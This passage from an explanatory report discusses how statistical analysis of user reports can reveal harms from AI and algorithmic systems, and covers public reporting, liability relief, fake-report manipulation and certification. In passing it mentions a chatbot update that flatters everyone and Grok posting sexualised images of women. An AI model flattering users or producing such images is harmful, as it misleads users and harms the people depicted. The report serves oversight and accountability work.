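If over-50s make as many reports per harm as everyone else, their risk is 1.75 times the average. If they make 25% more, their risk is 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. If they make twice as many, it is 0.875 times the average, and the software may be treating them better than others. The investigator therefore has to set a plausible limit on how much reporting varies, and the conclusion is no more reliable than that limit.

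The method can sometimes estimate the harm rate itself. Suppose unharmed members of a group report at the average rate for the whole population, and harmed members report at twice that rate. If the group as a whole reports at 1.5 times the average, half its members were harmed. But estimating how often unharmed people report requires evidence beyond the reports themselves.

Because reports arrive gradually, one version of the method uses the gambler's test described earlier, with a separate gambler for each group. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 10% across 29 groups, each gambler must reach £290 instead of £10.

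The researchers tried this on the real sequence of US reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, testing for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. This is quick, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had to estimate how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine, because the official figures gave age and sex separately.

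They then tested the method on real 2019 mortgage decisions by three large US lenders, with simulated reports from rejected applicants. With a threshold of 1.2 times the expected share, the gambler's test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who tended to complain. The groups it flagged first had been turned down despite healthy finances about 65% to 70% more often than average.

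A faster test was less reliable. When the simulation made applicants with the weakest finances the most likely to complain, one setting flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal. The calculation can show that a group is overrepresented in the reports, but someone still has to check whether the reports describe real harm.

The method also can't detect a harm that affects every group equally. If an update makes a chatbot flatter everyone, there may be no overrepresented group to find. Detecting that harm requires comparing the rates of reports before and after the update, which requires knowing how many people used the chatbot. When two groups are equally overrepresented, the test usually finds the larger one first, because evidence about a small minority may take longer to build up.

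Outsiders often don't know who uses a chatbot, so they lack the comparison rate. In August 2026, Dai described two efforts that might help: the AI Observatory, which gathers real conversations available online, and a new Anthropic programme for releasing data to researchers. Regulators could go further and require companies to publish basic user numbers, since these reveal much less than conversations do.

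### The case for letting anyone report

At a panel discussion in September 2026, Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, argued against leaving evaluation to a few approved organisations (Harvard Gazette, *Who's in charge here?*). If society chose 20 organisations and allowed nobody else to evaluate models, he said, it would probably miss interesting findings, "because we don't know what we don't know". He wanted the public to be able to submit reports too.

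Ghosh is also a lead author of FLARE-AI, so he has a stake in open reporting. His argument is still good, and the user audits described earlier support it, since lay testers found problems that experts had not. But that doesn't mean anyone should be able to issue a certificate. A passenger can discover that a chatbot is wrong about peanuts without being qualified to certify its safety. The public could supply evidence for accredited assessors to check.

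Ghosh also suggested that a government might encourage companies to respond by promising that a company "will not have liability" if it fixes a reported problem within 60 days. He made this remark on a panel and didn't specify which liability he meant. The idea has some appeal because a company may otherwise prefer not to receive reports that could later prove it knew about a danger.

But 60 days is far too long for some harms. At its early January 2026 pace, Grok would have posted at least 12 million more sexualised images of women in that time. Even if the airline corrected its chatbot on day 59, a passenger who had a severe reaction on day 40 should still be able to claim compensation.

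Relief could also encourage companies to test less before release, because they could fix whatever users found without penalty. A safer promise would cover only regulatory fines, set shorter deadlines for serious dangers, and exclude problems the company knew about or could easily have found. Someone outside the company should also confirm the fix, because the airline might otherwise correct its answer about peanuts and leave the same mistake about almonds.

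Ghosh's suggestion would protect only the company. People who look for flaws also need protection, and Longpre and colleagues consider legal protection essential for researchers acting in good faith.

### Flooding, manipulation and confidentiality

Open reporting could produce more reports than anyone can read. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users sent a report each week, OpenAI would receive 80,000. Reading them at five minutes each would take nearly 180 full-time staff. Software could group duplicates and send the most dangerous-looking cases to a person first, but a person should also read a random sample of the rest, in case the software consistently overlooks one kind of harm.

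Receiving too many reports is a reason to pay for sorting them, but not to exclude the public. The US vaccine database accepts voluntary reports from patients alongside compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats reporting systems in other industries as a model for AI, and notes that the US road safety regulator runs a portal for reporting defects.

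Manipulation is harder to deal with. In the hiring example, suppose the software treats everyone equally and over-50s make 40 of the 200 reports, matching their 20% share of applicants. A competitor could raise their share of reports to 35% by filing just 47 fake ones from invented over-50s. The regulator would then see the same 1.75 ratio as before, even though the software doesn't discriminate.

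Asking for proof that each person applied for a job would make this much harder, but it would also discourage people who fear that an employer might find out they complained. An independent body could verify people's identities without revealing them to the company. Even then, an unusual pattern should lead to an investigation, and any penalty should depend on its findings.

Publishing a user's report can warn other people about a flaw, but it can also cause harm, because the report may contain someone's medical history or instructions for making a chatbot do something dangerous. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default. This protects the people who report, but another organisation has to collect the reports before anyone can look for patterns.

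The public record doesn't need to include everything. For the airline, it could show that a chatbot gave wrong information about allergens, when the company learned of it, and when a retest confirmed the fix. Details of a security flaw could be withheld until affected companies had corrected it or a deadline had passed.

### Using reports in certification

It is unclear whether any certification scheme for AI already requires evidence from users. The EU's monitoring rules allow providers to use such evidence but do not require it. Researchers on the British participatory auditing project described earlier hope to influence future certification (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*).

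In workshops on SPARRA, the Scottish hospital prediction system, participants were most concerned that inaccurate scores could delay diagnoses for patients with few resources. They proposed comparing scores by income or employment, but SPARRA's underlying data don't include that information. Requiring this check for certification would therefore mean collecting more personal data, which patients might not want.

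An assessor could use many user reports at each recheck. She could ask for the complete list of reports since her last visit, choose a sample, and repeat the tests to see whether the company's fixes had worked. She should choose the sample herself, because the company could pick only problems it had fixed. She could also compare the list with reports sent to regulators and public databases, and ask the company for an explanation if it had received no complaints about a problem widely reported elsewhere.

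Some valid reports will describe harms that the standard doesn't cover. The assessor can't fail a system for these harms, but she can send the reports to the people who write the standard and to the market surveillance authority. The authority could act immediately on a serious danger, while the standard's writers decided, with the people affected, whether to add a requirement.
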